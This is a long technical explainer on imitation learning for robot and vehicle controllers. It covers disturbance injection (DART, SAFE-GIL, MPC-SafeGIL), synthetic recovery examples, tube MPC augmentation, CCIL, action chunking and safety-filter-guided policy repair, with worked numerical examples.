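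Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people, who demonstrated how a robot should push groceries aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. The learned controllers succeeded in 49% of trials with ordinary behaviour cloning and 79% with DART when the injected noise was scaled to three times the measured error. At six times the measured error, success fell to 72%, perhaps because people could no longer compensate well. DART may also suit people better than DAgger. In an earlier ten-person study that Laskey, Lee and Goldberg describe, behaviour cloning did better than DAgger. They suspect that people judge poorly what they should have done when they cannot see the effect of their answers. Under injected noise, a person controls the live system and sees every correction take effect.

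DART imitates the copy's errors, so it prepares the copy only for those. In the scalar example, the copy matches the expert exactly on the recorded states, so $\hat\Sigma$ is zero and DART adds no noise, but a gust can still bring the pole down. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that noise brings no improvement if the copy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. An error towards an obstacle also has the same effect on the fitted noise as an equally large error away from it.

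### SAFE-GIL pushes the expert towards failure

Random pushes also tend to cancel out. If the pole in the scalar example receives independent noise drawn uniformly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ at each step, its tilt has a standard deviation of 0.067 and exceeds 0.15 in about 0.7% of steps. By contrast, a constant push of 0.1 takes the tilt from 0 to 0.175 in three steps. The few examples beyond 0.15 would still be useful if the copy fitted every example exactly, but a network trained to minimise its average error can largely ignore them.

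Ciftci and colleagues therefore treat the future copying error as an adversary whose aim is to cause a failure. Nobody knows before training which errors the copy will make, so SAFE-GIL assumes the most dangerous ones up to some size $\bar d$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Describe the failure set by a function $l(x)$ that is positive outside it, and model the system as $\dot x = f(x, u + d)$ with $|d| \le \bar d$.
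2. Compute the reachability value function $V$ for this model. By treating $\bar d$ as an extra state that never changes, obtain $V(x;\bar d)$ for every bound in one computation.
3. At each step of a demonstration, draw a new bound $\bar d$ uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum $\bar d_{\max}$.
4. Find the disturbance $d^*$ within that bound that does most to lower $V$, assuming the best control in response:

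$$d^*(x;\bar d) = \arg\min_{|d|\le\bar d}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \nabla V(x;\bar d)\cdot f(x, u+d).$$

5. Apply the expert's action plus $d^*$, and store the state with the expert's own action.

For a wheeled robot that drives at constant speed and controls only its turn rate, the disturbance also affects only the turn rate. The disturbance $d^*$ is the largest allowed left turn if turning left lowers $V$, and the largest allowed right turn otherwise. The expert repeatedly steers the robot away from obstacles that the disturbance turns it towards.

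Drawing the bound at random avoids a maximum push at every step, which could bring the system too close to failure. It also produces more useful data by varying the pushes, since the actual size of the copy's errors is unknown. In the scalar example with $\bar d_{\max} = 0.1$, the outward push averages 0.05 and the tilt varies around 0.1. The tilt exceeds 0.15 in about 7% of steps, ten times as often as under uniform noise with the same maximum.

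Ciftci and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that drives at 1 metre per second, turns at up to 1 radian per second and must reach a goal among obstacles. The expert was an MPC controller that penalised distance to the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort. The copy was a small neural network that received the robot's position and heading. The researchers trained each type of copy from ten random initialisations and ran it from 100 random starting states.

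With $\bar d_{\max}$ at 60% of the maximum turn rate, SAFE-GIL's copies collided much less often than those of ordinary behaviour cloning, especially when there were few demonstrations. The undisturbed expert never came near some of the dangerous states, so adding more of its demonstrations improved safety only slowly. Ciftci and colleagues also trained copies with Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART, and none of these made the robot safer. They then varied the bound of their own method:

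| Maximum disturbance, as a share of the maximum turn rate | Collision rate | Mean cost of collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 2975 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 3089 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 3156 |

Tripling the bound on the disturbances reduced collisions by almost two thirds and raised the cost by 6%. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the higher cost to the training data, which contain fewer examples of efficient driving as the disturbances grow. Part of the increase may instead come from averaging the cost only over runs without a collision, because a safer copy's average then includes difficult starts on which a less safe copy crashed. A collision rate of 7% does not come close to meeting the hard constraint that safe sets are meant to enforce.

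The failure of random noise here is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues. A walking robot can fall after an error in almost any direction, and noise produces errors in every direction. The wheeled robot is in danger only near obstacles, which its expert avoids, so noise that averages to zero seldom brings it there. The result also depends on the size of the noise, as the test with random covariances showed.

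SAFE-GIL also reduced failures of a simulated taxiing aircraft and a small real quadrotor.

### Finding the worst disturbance without a grid

SAFE-GIL computes $V$ on a grid, which restricts it to systems with few dimensions and known equations and requires a new computation for every new arrangement of obstacles. MPC-SafeGIL, introduced by Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, replaces the value function with short simulated plans and needs only a simulator.

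They begin by reducing the contest between control and disturbance to a problem with a single player. They assume that the dynamics are *control-affine*, meaning that the action enters linearly:

$$x_{k+1} = f_1(x_k) + f_2(x_k)(u_k + d_k), \qquad |u_k| \le \bar u, \quad |d_k| \le \bar d < \bar u .$$

The control and the disturbance act in the same place. If the control pushes at full strength in the safest direction, the worst disturbance pushes back at full strength, leaving a net action of size $\bar u - \bar d$. One can therefore search for the safest net action $w$ with $|w| \le \bar u - \bar d$, and the worst disturbance is $\bar d$ in the direction opposite to $w$. In the scalar example, a disturbance of 0.05 leaves the motor 0.10 of its 0.15, enough to hold tilts up to $0.10/0.2 = 0.5$. This gives the same safe set as the two-player calculation.

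The proof uses a first-order approximation of $V$, under which a stronger push in the good direction is always better. This can fail over longer time steps. In a narrow gap between two obstacles, for example, the safest course may be straight ahead, so a disturbance to either side does harm. In the one-player problem, the control can choose a net action of zero there, as if it could cancel the disturbance before it took effect. Qiu and colleagues also apply the method to systems that are not control-affine, where they regard it as an approximation.

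Model predictive path integral control, a form of MPC that works by sampling, searches for the safest net action. It draws several hundred random action sequences, simulates them in parallel and scores each by $J$, the smallest distance to the failure set along the trajectory. It then takes a weighted average of the $K$ highest-scoring sequences and uses the first action of that average as $w^*$.

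The printed formula for the weights has the wrong sign. It gives each sequence a weight proportional to $\exp(-J/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights differ. That is the usual form when $J$ is a cost to be minimised, but here $J$ is a safety margin to be maximised, so the weight should be proportional to $\exp(J/\lambda)$. If two of the retained sequences have margins of 0.5 and 0.1 metres and $\lambda = 0.1$, the printed formula gives 98% of their combined weight to the more dangerous one. The error would have a limited effect because only the $K$ safest sequences enter the average, and it may be a misprint that is absent from the software.

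Qiu and colleagues compared the sampled disturbances with those from a full reachability computation for a car with three state variables. They used 1,000 sequences of 2 seconds each and bounded the disturbance at 0.5 radians per second. The mean squared difference over 100,000 random states was 0.19, which they call low. But each disturbance is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so the squared difference is 1 wherever the signs disagree. If the figure is in these units, the sampled disturbance had the wrong sign in about 19% of the states. This may not matter much for generating varied demonstrations, because the expert's action is still a correct label in whatever state the disturbance leads to.

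The main test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk 10 metres past four cylinders. The copy of the expert received 92 numbers as input, including 54 laser distance readings. It commanded a forward speed and a turn rate, which a separate controller turned into leg movements. The expert was an MPC planner with a simplified three-state model. The disturbances, up to 70% of the action limits, came from simulations of the full robot. Each demonstration used a new random arrangement of obstacles, and the test used another that was not in the training data. Qiu and colleagues trained ten copies per method and ran each one 20 times.

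Controllers trained with MPC-SafeGIL collided less often and reached the goal more often than those trained with behaviour cloning, at every number of demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues report a collision rate of about 25% for MPC-SafeGIL with 80 demonstrations. In a separate comparison of disturbance bounds, the rate was 37% at a bound of 0.3, 34% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.7. A run counts as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision, so some of the increase in success rate follows directly from the drop in collisions.

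Results for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) show that a low collision rate alone is not enough. GAIL trains a second network to tell the copy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the copy for being hard to distinguish from the expert. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL's copies collided about as rarely as MPC-SafeGIL's but reached the goal much less often, because they circled obstacles or missed the goal when close to it. With more demonstrations, they took more direct routes and collided more often.

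Gaussian and uniform noise again brought no improvement on the four-legged robot, while DART helped somewhat. But in a simulated car race, random noise clearly helped. On a track that the copies had not seen, the best copy from behaviour cloning drove about 26 metres on average before the run ended, compared with 43 and 49 metres for the best copies trained with uniform and Gaussian noise, and 68 metres for the best from MPC-SafeGIL. Qiu and colleagues suggest that at racing speed even a slight push takes the car into new states.

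### Risks and requirements

Disturbing the expert is a safer way to collect data than letting a partly trained copy control the system, but the expert can still fail under the disturbance. In the scalar example, the expert withstands a constant push of 0.1 but not one of 0.11. Under the larger push, starting from a tilt of 0.1, it reaches the motor's limit at the fifth step, leaves the safe set at step 25 and lets the pole fall at step 27. An expert that always applied full correction would have kept the pole up. SAFE-GIL's value function assumes the best possible control, so a state that counts as safe under a given disturbance may still be too difficult for the actual expert. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that a safety filter could take over during recording when the expert cannot cope.

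Disturbing the expert in simulation avoids the physical danger. Qiu and colleagues recorded demonstrations for a small quadrotor in simulation, then tested the learned controllers on a real obstacle course. The controller trained with MPC-SafeGIL completed 9 of 12 flights without a collision, and the one trained with behaviour cloning completed 3. One recurring fault of the behaviour cloning controller was that it correctly backed away from an obstacle but then kept flying backwards, even when a way forward opened. The undisturbed expert had rarely flown backwards, so its demonstrations seldom showed how to resume the flight.

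There is no general rule for choosing the size of the disturbance. A very small disturbance adds little to the data, as with the push of 0.05 in the scalar example, while one that is too large puts failures in the demonstrations by leading to states from which nobody can recover. Ciftci and colleagues recommend 20–30% of the action limits as the best balance between safety and performance, although their wheeled robot had a collision rate of 19% with a bound of 20%. Qiu and colleagues used 20% for the racing car, 50% for the quadrotor and 70% for the four-legged robot. Each new bound also requires new demonstrations, which take little effort to collect from a software expert but much more from a person.

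The expert's corrections must also be worth copying. *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) notes that disturbance injection usually assumes optimal demonstrations, and that with demonstrations of mixed quality it produces controllers that are stable but perform the task poorly. Its method, tested on an excavation robot, gives more weight to demonstrations that achieved more. An expert may also have several good actions in the same state, such as passing an obstacle on either side. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) combines optimised disturbances with a controller that can represent more than one action per state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* warns that disturbances can also hide what the expert intended if the expert's choice depends on what happened earlier.

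SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL need a failure set written down in advance. This is easy for walls, cylinders and the edge of a runway, where $l(x)$ is a distance, but much harder for rules such as keeping a considerate distance from pedestrians. The failure set, the dynamics model and the exact state are needed only during recording, and the learned controller can then work from a camera or distance sensors alone. Random noise and DART need no failure set. A person can also supply the disturbances, as in *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), where a second operator changes the scene, the instructions or the physical conditions while the first controls a robot arm. All these methods require an expert who can perform the task again under disturbance, so they cannot improve a data set once the expert is no longer available.

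## Can recovery examples be made from demonstrations already recorded?

When the expert is no longer available, engineers can create the recovery examples that the recordings lack. In *synthetic perturbation*, they take a recorded state, move it off the demonstrated path, and compute an action that leads back. They then train the learned controller on these synthetic state-action pairs together with the recorded ones.

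An engineer can easily move a recorded state, but finding the right action for the new state is harder. Suppose a demonstration in the scalar example rests at a tilt of 0, where the expert applies no correction. If the engineer moves that state to 0.1 but keeps the recorded action, the copy learns to do nothing at 0.1, and the tilt then grows by a fifth per step. The expert would have applied $-0.07$. Without the expert, calculating that action requires some model of how the system responds.

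Much data augmentation in imitation learning avoids this difficulty because it does not change the robot's state. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, note that most of it adds noise or distortions to camera images and keeps the action label. The label is still correct if only the image has changed. This kind of augmentation reduces overfitting but adds no examples of recovery.

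### Shifted roads and perturbed drives

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s, is the classic example of synthetic perturbation. Dean Pomerleau trained it on camera images recorded while a person drove. Because a good driver stays in the lane, his software also shifted and rotated each image to show the road as if the van were too far to one side or pointing the wrong way. It then used geometry to calculate the corrective label, which was the steering that would return the van to the driver's path. The shifted images were calculated as if the ground were flat, and the steering calculation did not account for obstacles.

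At the self-driving company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) found that 30 million examples of driving were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex situations. They perturbed recorded trajectories so that some led to collisions or off the road, and added terms to the training loss that penalise such events. The two changes depend on each other. Almost nothing goes wrong in recordings of competent driving, so the penalties would have little effect without the perturbed trajectories. With the penalties, the network also learns what to avoid in states where no action would lead safely back. In experiments that removed parts of the method, they found that each change mattered, and their model went on to drive a real car.

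Tagliabue and colleagues describe later self-driving research that kept ALVINN's method of transforming images but used a feedback controller to compute the action labels. If a robot's expert is an MPC controller, the expert may already contain such a feedback controller.

### How tube MPC keeps a system near its plan

Ordinary MPC makes its plan as if no disturbance will occur and relies on replanning to deal with any that do. *Tube MPC* allows for disturbances in advance. For a linear system, let

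$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad w_k \in \mathcal{W},$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics and $\mathcal{W}$ is a bounded set that contains every disturbance $w_k$ the designer expects. The controller has four parts.

1. A *nominal plan* gives states $z_k$ and actions $v_k$ for an imaginary system without disturbances: $z_{k+1} = Az_k + Bv_k$.
2. A *feedback law* corrects deviations from the plan with a fixed matrix $K$: $u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k)$.
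3. The *tube* is a set $\mathcal{E}$ of deviations that the system cannot leave. Subtracting the plan from the real dynamics shows that the deviation $e_k = x_k - z_k$ follows

$$e_{k+1} = (A+BK)e_k + w_k .$$

The plan does not appear in this equation, so the same set $\mathcal{E}$ works for every plan. This set must satisfy $(A+BK)e + w \in \mathcal{E}$ for every $e \in \mathcal{E}$ and every $w \in \mathcal{W}$.

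4. *Tightened constraints* leave room for the tube. The planner accepts a nominal state $z$ only if $z + e$ obeys the state constraints for every $e \in \mathcal{E}$, and a nominal action $v$ only if $v + Ke$ is within the action limits for every such $e$.

If the deviation starts inside the tube, it stays there, so the real system obeys the original constraints for every disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$. The controller can replan at every step and may choose a new nominal starting state each time, as long as the actual state lies in the tube around it.

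In the scalar example, let the disturbance be at most 0.05 and let $K = -0.7$, the expert's gain near the centre. Deviations then follow $e_{k+1} = 0.5e_k + w_k$, and the tube is $|e| \le 0.1$, because $0.5(0.1) + 0.05 = 0.1$. This lowers the limit on the nominal tilt from 1 to 0.9. Correcting a deviation of 0.1 takes 0.07 of the motor's 0.15, and the remaining 0.08 lets the plan hold nominal tilts up to 0.4. The actual tilt can therefore be as large as 0.5, the same boundary that reachability analysis gave for this disturbance. Splitting the input between plan and correction loses none of the safe set here, though in more dimensions a fixed $K$ usually loses part of it.

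Like any MPC plan, the nominal plan should end in a set already known to be safe. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) omits this requirement and relies on a long horizon instead. In the scalar example, a 20-step plan without the requirement would also allow nominal tilts between 0.4 and about 0.413, which the plan cannot hold forever.

### Drawing extra examples from the tube

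The tube shows where disturbances could take the system, and the feedback law provides an action for each of those places. Tagliabue and colleagues use both to extend a demonstration. At each recorded step they pick extra states $x^+$ from the tube around the nominal state $z$ and label them with

$$u^+ = v + K(x^+ - z).$$

Each label costs one small matrix multiplication, whereas asking the expert would mean solving a new optimisation problem.

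They enclose the tube in a box and take states from its surface, where the worst disturbances would push the system. For the eight state variables of their multirotor (a drone with several propellers), the centres of the box's faces give 16 extra states per step and its corners give 256. A seven-second demonstration with 70 steps therefore yields 1,120 extra examples from the face centres or 17,920 from the corners.

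Zhang and colleagues showed that random noise during recording spreads the data furthest in the directions where errors grow most. The tube also extends furthest in those directions, because it adds up the lasting effects of the worst disturbances.

Tagliabue and How tested the method on a simulated multirotor flying a figure of eight. They designed the tube for forces up to 35% of the drone's weight, recorded the demonstrations in still air, and tested the learned controllers in wind with a force of 25–30% of the weight. A flight counted as a success if it violated no state constraint.

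| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations before average success first reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
| Behaviour cloning, expert disturbed at random | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger, random disturbances during recording | 99.1% | 20 |
| Behaviour cloning, 16 extra states per step from 5% of the tube | 53.5% | not reached |
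| Behaviour cloning, 16 extra states per step from the full tube | 99.9% | 1 |

The success rates are averages over the later rounds of training, or over the first 11 demonstrations for the full-tube method. The most informative comparison is between the two rows with 16 extra states per step. Both methods label these states with the feedback law, so the difference in success comes from how far the states lie from the path. Recording and training took 3.8 seconds with 16 extra states per step, compared with 10.8 seconds for DAgger with random disturbances. Using 256 extra states increased the time to 114 seconds and did not improve success.

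A copy trained on one simulated demonstration also worked in real flights, where it followed the figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres per second while three leaf blowers disturbed it. In another test, the drone flew a circle close to its position limits. When it carried a hanging load in wind, ordinary MPC broke those limits, but tube MPC and its copy did not. Tube MPC tracked the circle less accurately because it kept a tube's width away from the limits. Without any disturbance, its average horizontal error was 0.27 metres, against 0.15 metres for ordinary MPC.

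The tightened constraints also determine how close the added states come to the boundary. If the plan runs as near to a limit as these constraints allow, the tube reaches the limit without crossing it, and the learned controller is trained on recoveries that start there. If the demonstration never went near an obstacle, the added states stay away from it too, because the tube has the same width everywhere. SAFE-GIL instead uses disturbances that push the system toward failure.

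### When the tube is wrong

The system stays in the tube only if every disturbance lies in $\mathcal{W}$, and the copy's own errors count toward that limit. With a limit of 0.05 in the scalar example, a wind of 0.03 leaves at most 0.02 for copying errors. A gust that tilts the pole from 0 to 0.5 far exceeds the limit. If the demonstration rests at 0, the extra states are $\pm 0.1$ with labels $\mp 0.07$, and the pole falls, as before, if the copy holds its last value beyond those states.

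A larger assumed disturbance would prevent this failure. With $K = -0.7$, the motor can handle disturbances up to about 0.107. At that limit, the tube is $\pm 0.214$ and the labels at its edges are the full correction of 0.15. If the copy interpolates linearly, the resting demonstration and two extra states are then enough for it to reproduce the expert at every tilt. But this leaves no motor power for the nominal plan, so the planner can only rest at 0.

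Tagliabue and How also tested a modelling error that the tube was not designed to handle, by changing the drag coefficients between training and testing. Networks trained on tube samples succeeded in every flight after one demonstration. Every other method eventually reached at least 99.9% success, so the test was too easy to show how large a modelling error tube sampling tolerates. Tagliabue and How estimated the tube from simulations with random disturbances, which can miss the worst case. The robustness proof for tube MPC does not automatically cover a network that copies it, and they leave certificates for the network to future work.

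Staying inside a tube may not be accurate enough under large disturbances. In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023) add a network that estimates the current conditions from recent states and actions, and they give this estimate to the copy as an extra input. During training, they recompute the model, the feedback matrix and the tube whenever the simulated conditions change. In simulation, the adaptive copy had an average position error of 6.1 centimetres in wind with a force of about half the drone's weight, 36% stronger than any in training.

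### A flip from two demonstrations

A drone that turns upside down does not behave like a linear system, so one fixed matrix $K$ cannot correct its deviations. Nonlinear tube MPC instead uses a second MPC controller to pull the system back to the plan, so labelling every extra state would require a full optimisation, which would remove the method's main advantage.

Tagliabue and How approximate the second controller near the recorded path. At each step they compute a *sensitivity matrix*, which gives the rate at which the optimal action changes with each state variable, and use it in place of $K$. Computing the matrix takes about 2.3 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time for a full solution, and the same matrix labels every extra state at that step. The error in a label is at most

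$$D\,\lVert x^+ - x \rVert^2,$$

so it can grow with the square of the distance from the recorded state $x$. The constant $D$ is hard to calculate for a system of this size.

In simulated wind with forces of up to 30% of the drone's weight, copies trained on one augmented demonstration completed the flip in every test without violating a constraint. DAgger with random disturbances did so in 97% of tests after 100 demonstrations and 99% after 200. The early copies were safe but flew poorly. In still air, the cost of the version that later flew on the real drone differed from the expert's by 579% after one demonstration, 366% after two and 110% after ten. The demonstrations after the first had no extra states, and they replaced the augmented data. For one version based on behaviour cloning, this change improved tracking but lowered success in wind from 100% to 97%.

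The real drone flipped successfully five times in a row using a copy trained in about 100 seconds on two simulated demonstrations. It also succeeded in three flights with a hanging load and three with a surface that added drag. For these last six flights, Tagliabue and How strengthened the separate controller that handled the drone's orientation, so the copy was not solely responsible for their success.

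### Learning the model from the demonstrations

Tube augmentation needs an expert with a known model and a known feedback law, which a person does not have. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, try to do without either by learning the dynamics from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, short for continuity-based corrective labels for imitation learning, has these steps:

1. Train a network $\hat g$ to predict the change in state, so that $x_{k+1} \approx x_k + \hat g(x_k, u_k)$. Add a penalty wherever the prediction changes faster with the state than a chosen limit $L$ allows.
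2. Use $\hat g$ to find new states from which an action leads back to a recorded state.
3. Reject any new state that lies too far from the recorded one, and train the copy on the rest together with the original data.

Most physical systems respond smoothly to small changes, so a smooth model should stay roughly correct a short distance beyond its data. This assumption fails during contact, such as when a foot hits the ground. The penalty therefore allows steep changes where fitting the data requires them, and the rejection step is meant to remove labels from those regions.

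Ke and colleagues generate two kinds of label. A *BackTrack* label pairs the recorded action with a different state from which that action would lead to the recorded state. In the scalar example, if the outermost recorded tilt is 0.1 with the action $-0.07$, the new state is 0.142, since $1.2(0.142) - 0.07 = 0.1$. A copy that holds its last value outside the data already applies $-0.07$ at 0.142, so training on this label would not change its action there.

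To make a *DisturbedAction* label, we change the recorded action slightly and look for a state from which the changed action reaches the expert's next state. The expert's action of $-0.07$ moves the pole from a tilt of 0.1 to 0.05. An action of $-0.10$ reaches 0.05 from a tilt of 0.125. If the copy learns $-0.10$ there and holds that value at larger tilts, it recovers from any tilt below 0.5, instead of only those below 0.35.

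These labels depend on the accuracy of $\hat g$, and the demonstrations may reveal little about the dynamics. In the scalar example the expert always applies $-0.7x$ near the centre, so the data show only that the tilt halves at each step. Both the true rule, $1.2x + u$, and a false one, $0.29x - 0.3u$, in which the motor pushes the wrong way, fit the data perfectly. The false rule pairs a tilt of 0.131 with an action of only $-0.04$, because it predicts that the next tilt will be 0.05. The next tilt is actually 0.117, and a copy that also applies $-0.04$ at larger tilts recovers only from tilts below 0.2.

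For these labels, Ke and colleagues prove that the model's error is at most

$$K_A\lVert\Delta\rVert + (1+K_S)\lVert x^G - x\rVert + \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the action, $x^G$ the new state, $K_A$ and $K_S$ the greatest rates at which the true change in state varies with the action and the state, and $\epsilon$ the error left in solving for the new state. In the example the bound is $0.03 + 1.2(0.031) = 0.067$, which is exactly the error that occurs. The bound is therefore correct but cannot ensure that a label is a good one.

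The smoothness penalty helps by narrowing the set of possible models. If $\hat g$ may change by at most 0.5 per unit of tilt, no linear rule in which the motor pushes the wrong way can fit the data. The linear rules that still fit give the motor anywhere from no effect to 1.43 times its true effect. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem for unstable systems also covers this method, because it learns only from the expert's demonstrations. A learned model can improve the copy in many practical cases, but it cannot rule out exponential error growth in the worst case. The theorem does not cover tube augmentation, where the designer supplies the dynamics.

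Ke and colleagues report that, on 14 simulated tasks, their method did best on 10 and about as well as behaviour cloning on the others. On a pendulum with known equations, the labels missed their target by 0.024 on average, within the theoretical bound of about 0.065. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot with noisy sensors and motors, the average score rose from 1,984 for behaviour cloning to 2,631. The expert scored 3,234 without noise. A simpler method, which adds noise to the data instead of learning a model, had a higher average score on three of the eight walking and manipulation tasks.

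There is less evidence on safety. In a simulated car race with laser distance readings as input, controllers trained with the method crashed less often than those trained with any of the methods it was compared with. But the method has no information about the constraint set. It keeps new states close to the recorded ones, so they come near an obstacle only if the expert did, but nothing prevents a new state from lying inside the obstacle. Ke and colleagues also warn that corrections towards the data may confine the controller to a small part of what the expert did and prevent it from finishing the task.

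### Action chunks instead of new examples

Some systems return to their path without any corrective examples, as long as the learned controller does not interfere. A robot arm that receives target positions often does this, because a fast low-level controller steadies it around each target. For such systems, the original demonstrations are enough if the learned controller uses long enough action chunks, which Zhang and colleagues proved prevent exponential error growth.

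Their theorem assumes that the controller finds the $\ell$ actions of a chunk by simulating itself in an imagined version of the system. The imagined system can be inaccurate, and in practice it may exist only implicitly in the network. If the controller stabilises the imagined system and $\ell$ is long enough, then

$$J_{\text{traj}} \le C\,J_{\text{demo}},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the length of the episode. The required $\ell$ grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the controller.

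A small example shows the effect. Let the real system be $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + u_k$, with an expert that rests at 0 and does nothing. The copy also does nothing at 0 but wrongly applies $u = 0.3x$ elsewhere. If it looks at every step, each deviation grows by 10% per step. Now suppose the copy plans in an imagined system $0.5x + u$, in which its deviations shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step. It plans the actions $0.3x_0$, $0.24x_0$, $0.192x_0$ and so on. After a chunk of $\ell$ steps, the real deviation is

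$$0.8^{\ell}\,(1 + 0.375\,\ell)\,x_0 .$$

With four-step chunks, deviations still grow by a factor of 1.02 per chunk. With five steps the factor is 0.94 and with ten it is 0.51, so deviations shrink. The copy is no more accurate than before, but it feeds its error back less often, so the system has time to settle.

The number of actions a controller carries out before replanning matters more than the number it predicts. A controller that predicts ten actions but replans after the first one still feeds its error back at every step. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the prediction had a smaller effect. The controllers received the full state, so missing information cannot explain the gain.

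Chunking requires no corrective labels and no explicit model, but the demonstrations still contain no states near the constraint boundary. The theorem limits the distance from the expert's path, and even a short distance can be unsafe beside an obstacle. The controller also cannot respond to anything new during a chunk. Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise during recording further improved results on the tool task, but that requires the expert to record new demonstrations.

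## Can an unsafe controller be repaired by changing its trajectories?

A finished controller may do its task well but sometimes need a safety filter to prevent a violation. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses the filter's interventions to retrain such a controller until it no longer needs them. The method does not assume access to the original training data.

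One reason to do this is speed. In their driving simulation, the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The neural network computed one in 0.0003 seconds, but the filter took 0.39 seconds. That is too slow for a real car, which can't wait for the filter as a simulator can.

Switching between controller and filter can also make the motion worse. In the scalar example, suppose the weak controller $u = -0.1x$ lets the tilt grow by 10% per step, and a filter applies full correction whenever the next tilt would exceed 0.75. From 0.5, the tilt reaches 0.732 in four steps. The filter then acts for eight steps and the controller for one, which brings the tilt to 0.740, so the filter has to take over again.

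### Retraining on the filter's actions

The simplest remedy, which Zhou and colleagues call naive repair, has three steps:

1. Run the controller with its filter and record each state and the action that the system received.
2. Stop if the filter never intervened.
3. Otherwise, retrain the controller on all the records so far and repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds.

As in DAgger, the current controller influences which states enter the data, but here the filter prevents crashes during collection. However, the filter selects actions only for safety, not for how well they suit the task, and the controller learns to imitate them.

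Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting loss of performance for an episode of $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Their bound contains a term that grows with $H^2$, but we can get a tighter bound by reasoning from the first intervention, as Ross and Bagnell do from a copy's first mistake. If the filter intervenes in a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of episodes, the extra cost is at most $\epsilon_1 H$. Even a controller that reproduced the filtered behaviour perfectly would incur this loss.

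### Moving back towards the original controller

Zhou and colleagues therefore look for new parameters $\theta$ that make the filter unnecessary while changing the original controller $\pi_0$ as little as possible. They need the network's weights and derivatives, a model of the dynamics, and a function $\varphi(x)$ that is positive in unsafe states. They do not need to know what cost the original controller was meant to minimise. The algorithm works as follows:

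1. Apply naive repair until a batch of runs needs no intervention. Call the resulting controller $\pi_i$ and its runs, with states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$, the *nominal trajectories*.
2. Approximate the dynamics near each nominal trajectory by a linear rule for small changes,

$$\delta x_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta x_t + B_t\,\delta u_t .$$

3. Relate these changes to the parameters. An action can change because the state is different or because the parameters are:

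$$\delta u_t \approx \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x}\,\delta x_t + \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial \theta}\,\delta\theta .$$

Let $p_t$ be the second part, $\delta u_t - \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x}\delta x_t$.

4. Find the changes that bring the actions closest to the original controller's without making any state unsafe:

$$\min_{\delta x,\,\delta u}\ \sum_t \lVert \pi_i(x_t) + p_t - \pi_0(x_t)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(x_t + \delta x_t) \le 0 .$$

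5. Solve the equation in step 3 for $\delta\theta$, or train the controller on the shifted states and actions.
6. Apply naive repair to the new controller, in case it is unsafe, and repeat from step 2.

The algorithm stops when a round barely changes the total deviation from $\pi_0$, or after a fixed number of rounds. If naive repair fails in a later round, the algorithm returns the last controller that passed. If naive repair fails at the start, there is no safe controller to improve, so the whole repair fails.

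The objective in step 4 is the standard Gauss–Newton form. Zhou and colleagues print a formula whose quadratic term has an extra factor $r^2$, where $r$ is the remaining difference from the original action. For a single action without constraints, the best $p_t$ would then be $-1/r$ instead of $-r$, so the steps would grow as the controller approached the original. This may be an error only in the paper, not in the software.

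The deviation is a function of the parameters, but the safety constraint applies to the states, and each state depends on the parameters through every earlier action. Zhou and colleagues therefore optimise over trajectories, since the objective and the constraint fit into one ordinary control problem when written in terms of $\delta x$ and $\delta u$. However, a single $\delta\theta$ may not produce all the changes the solution requires. For example, two trajectories may pass through the same state and need different actions there.

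The nominal trajectories have to be safe to guarantee that the problem in step 4 has a solution. If they are safe, leaving them unchanged satisfies every constraint. If a trajectory is unsafe, the problem might have no solution, or only solutions so far from it that the linear approximations no longer hold.

### Constraints as penalties

Zhou and colleagues solve step 4 with a constrained version of the *iterative linear-quadratic regulator* (iLQR). Ordinary iLQR approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around a trajectory. It works backwards from the last step to find a correction $\delta u_t = k_t + K_t\,\delta x_t$, simulates the corrected trajectory, and repeats. It cannot handle constraints, so the constrained version adds a penalty such as $\exp(M\varphi(x_t))$ to the cost, with a large $M$.

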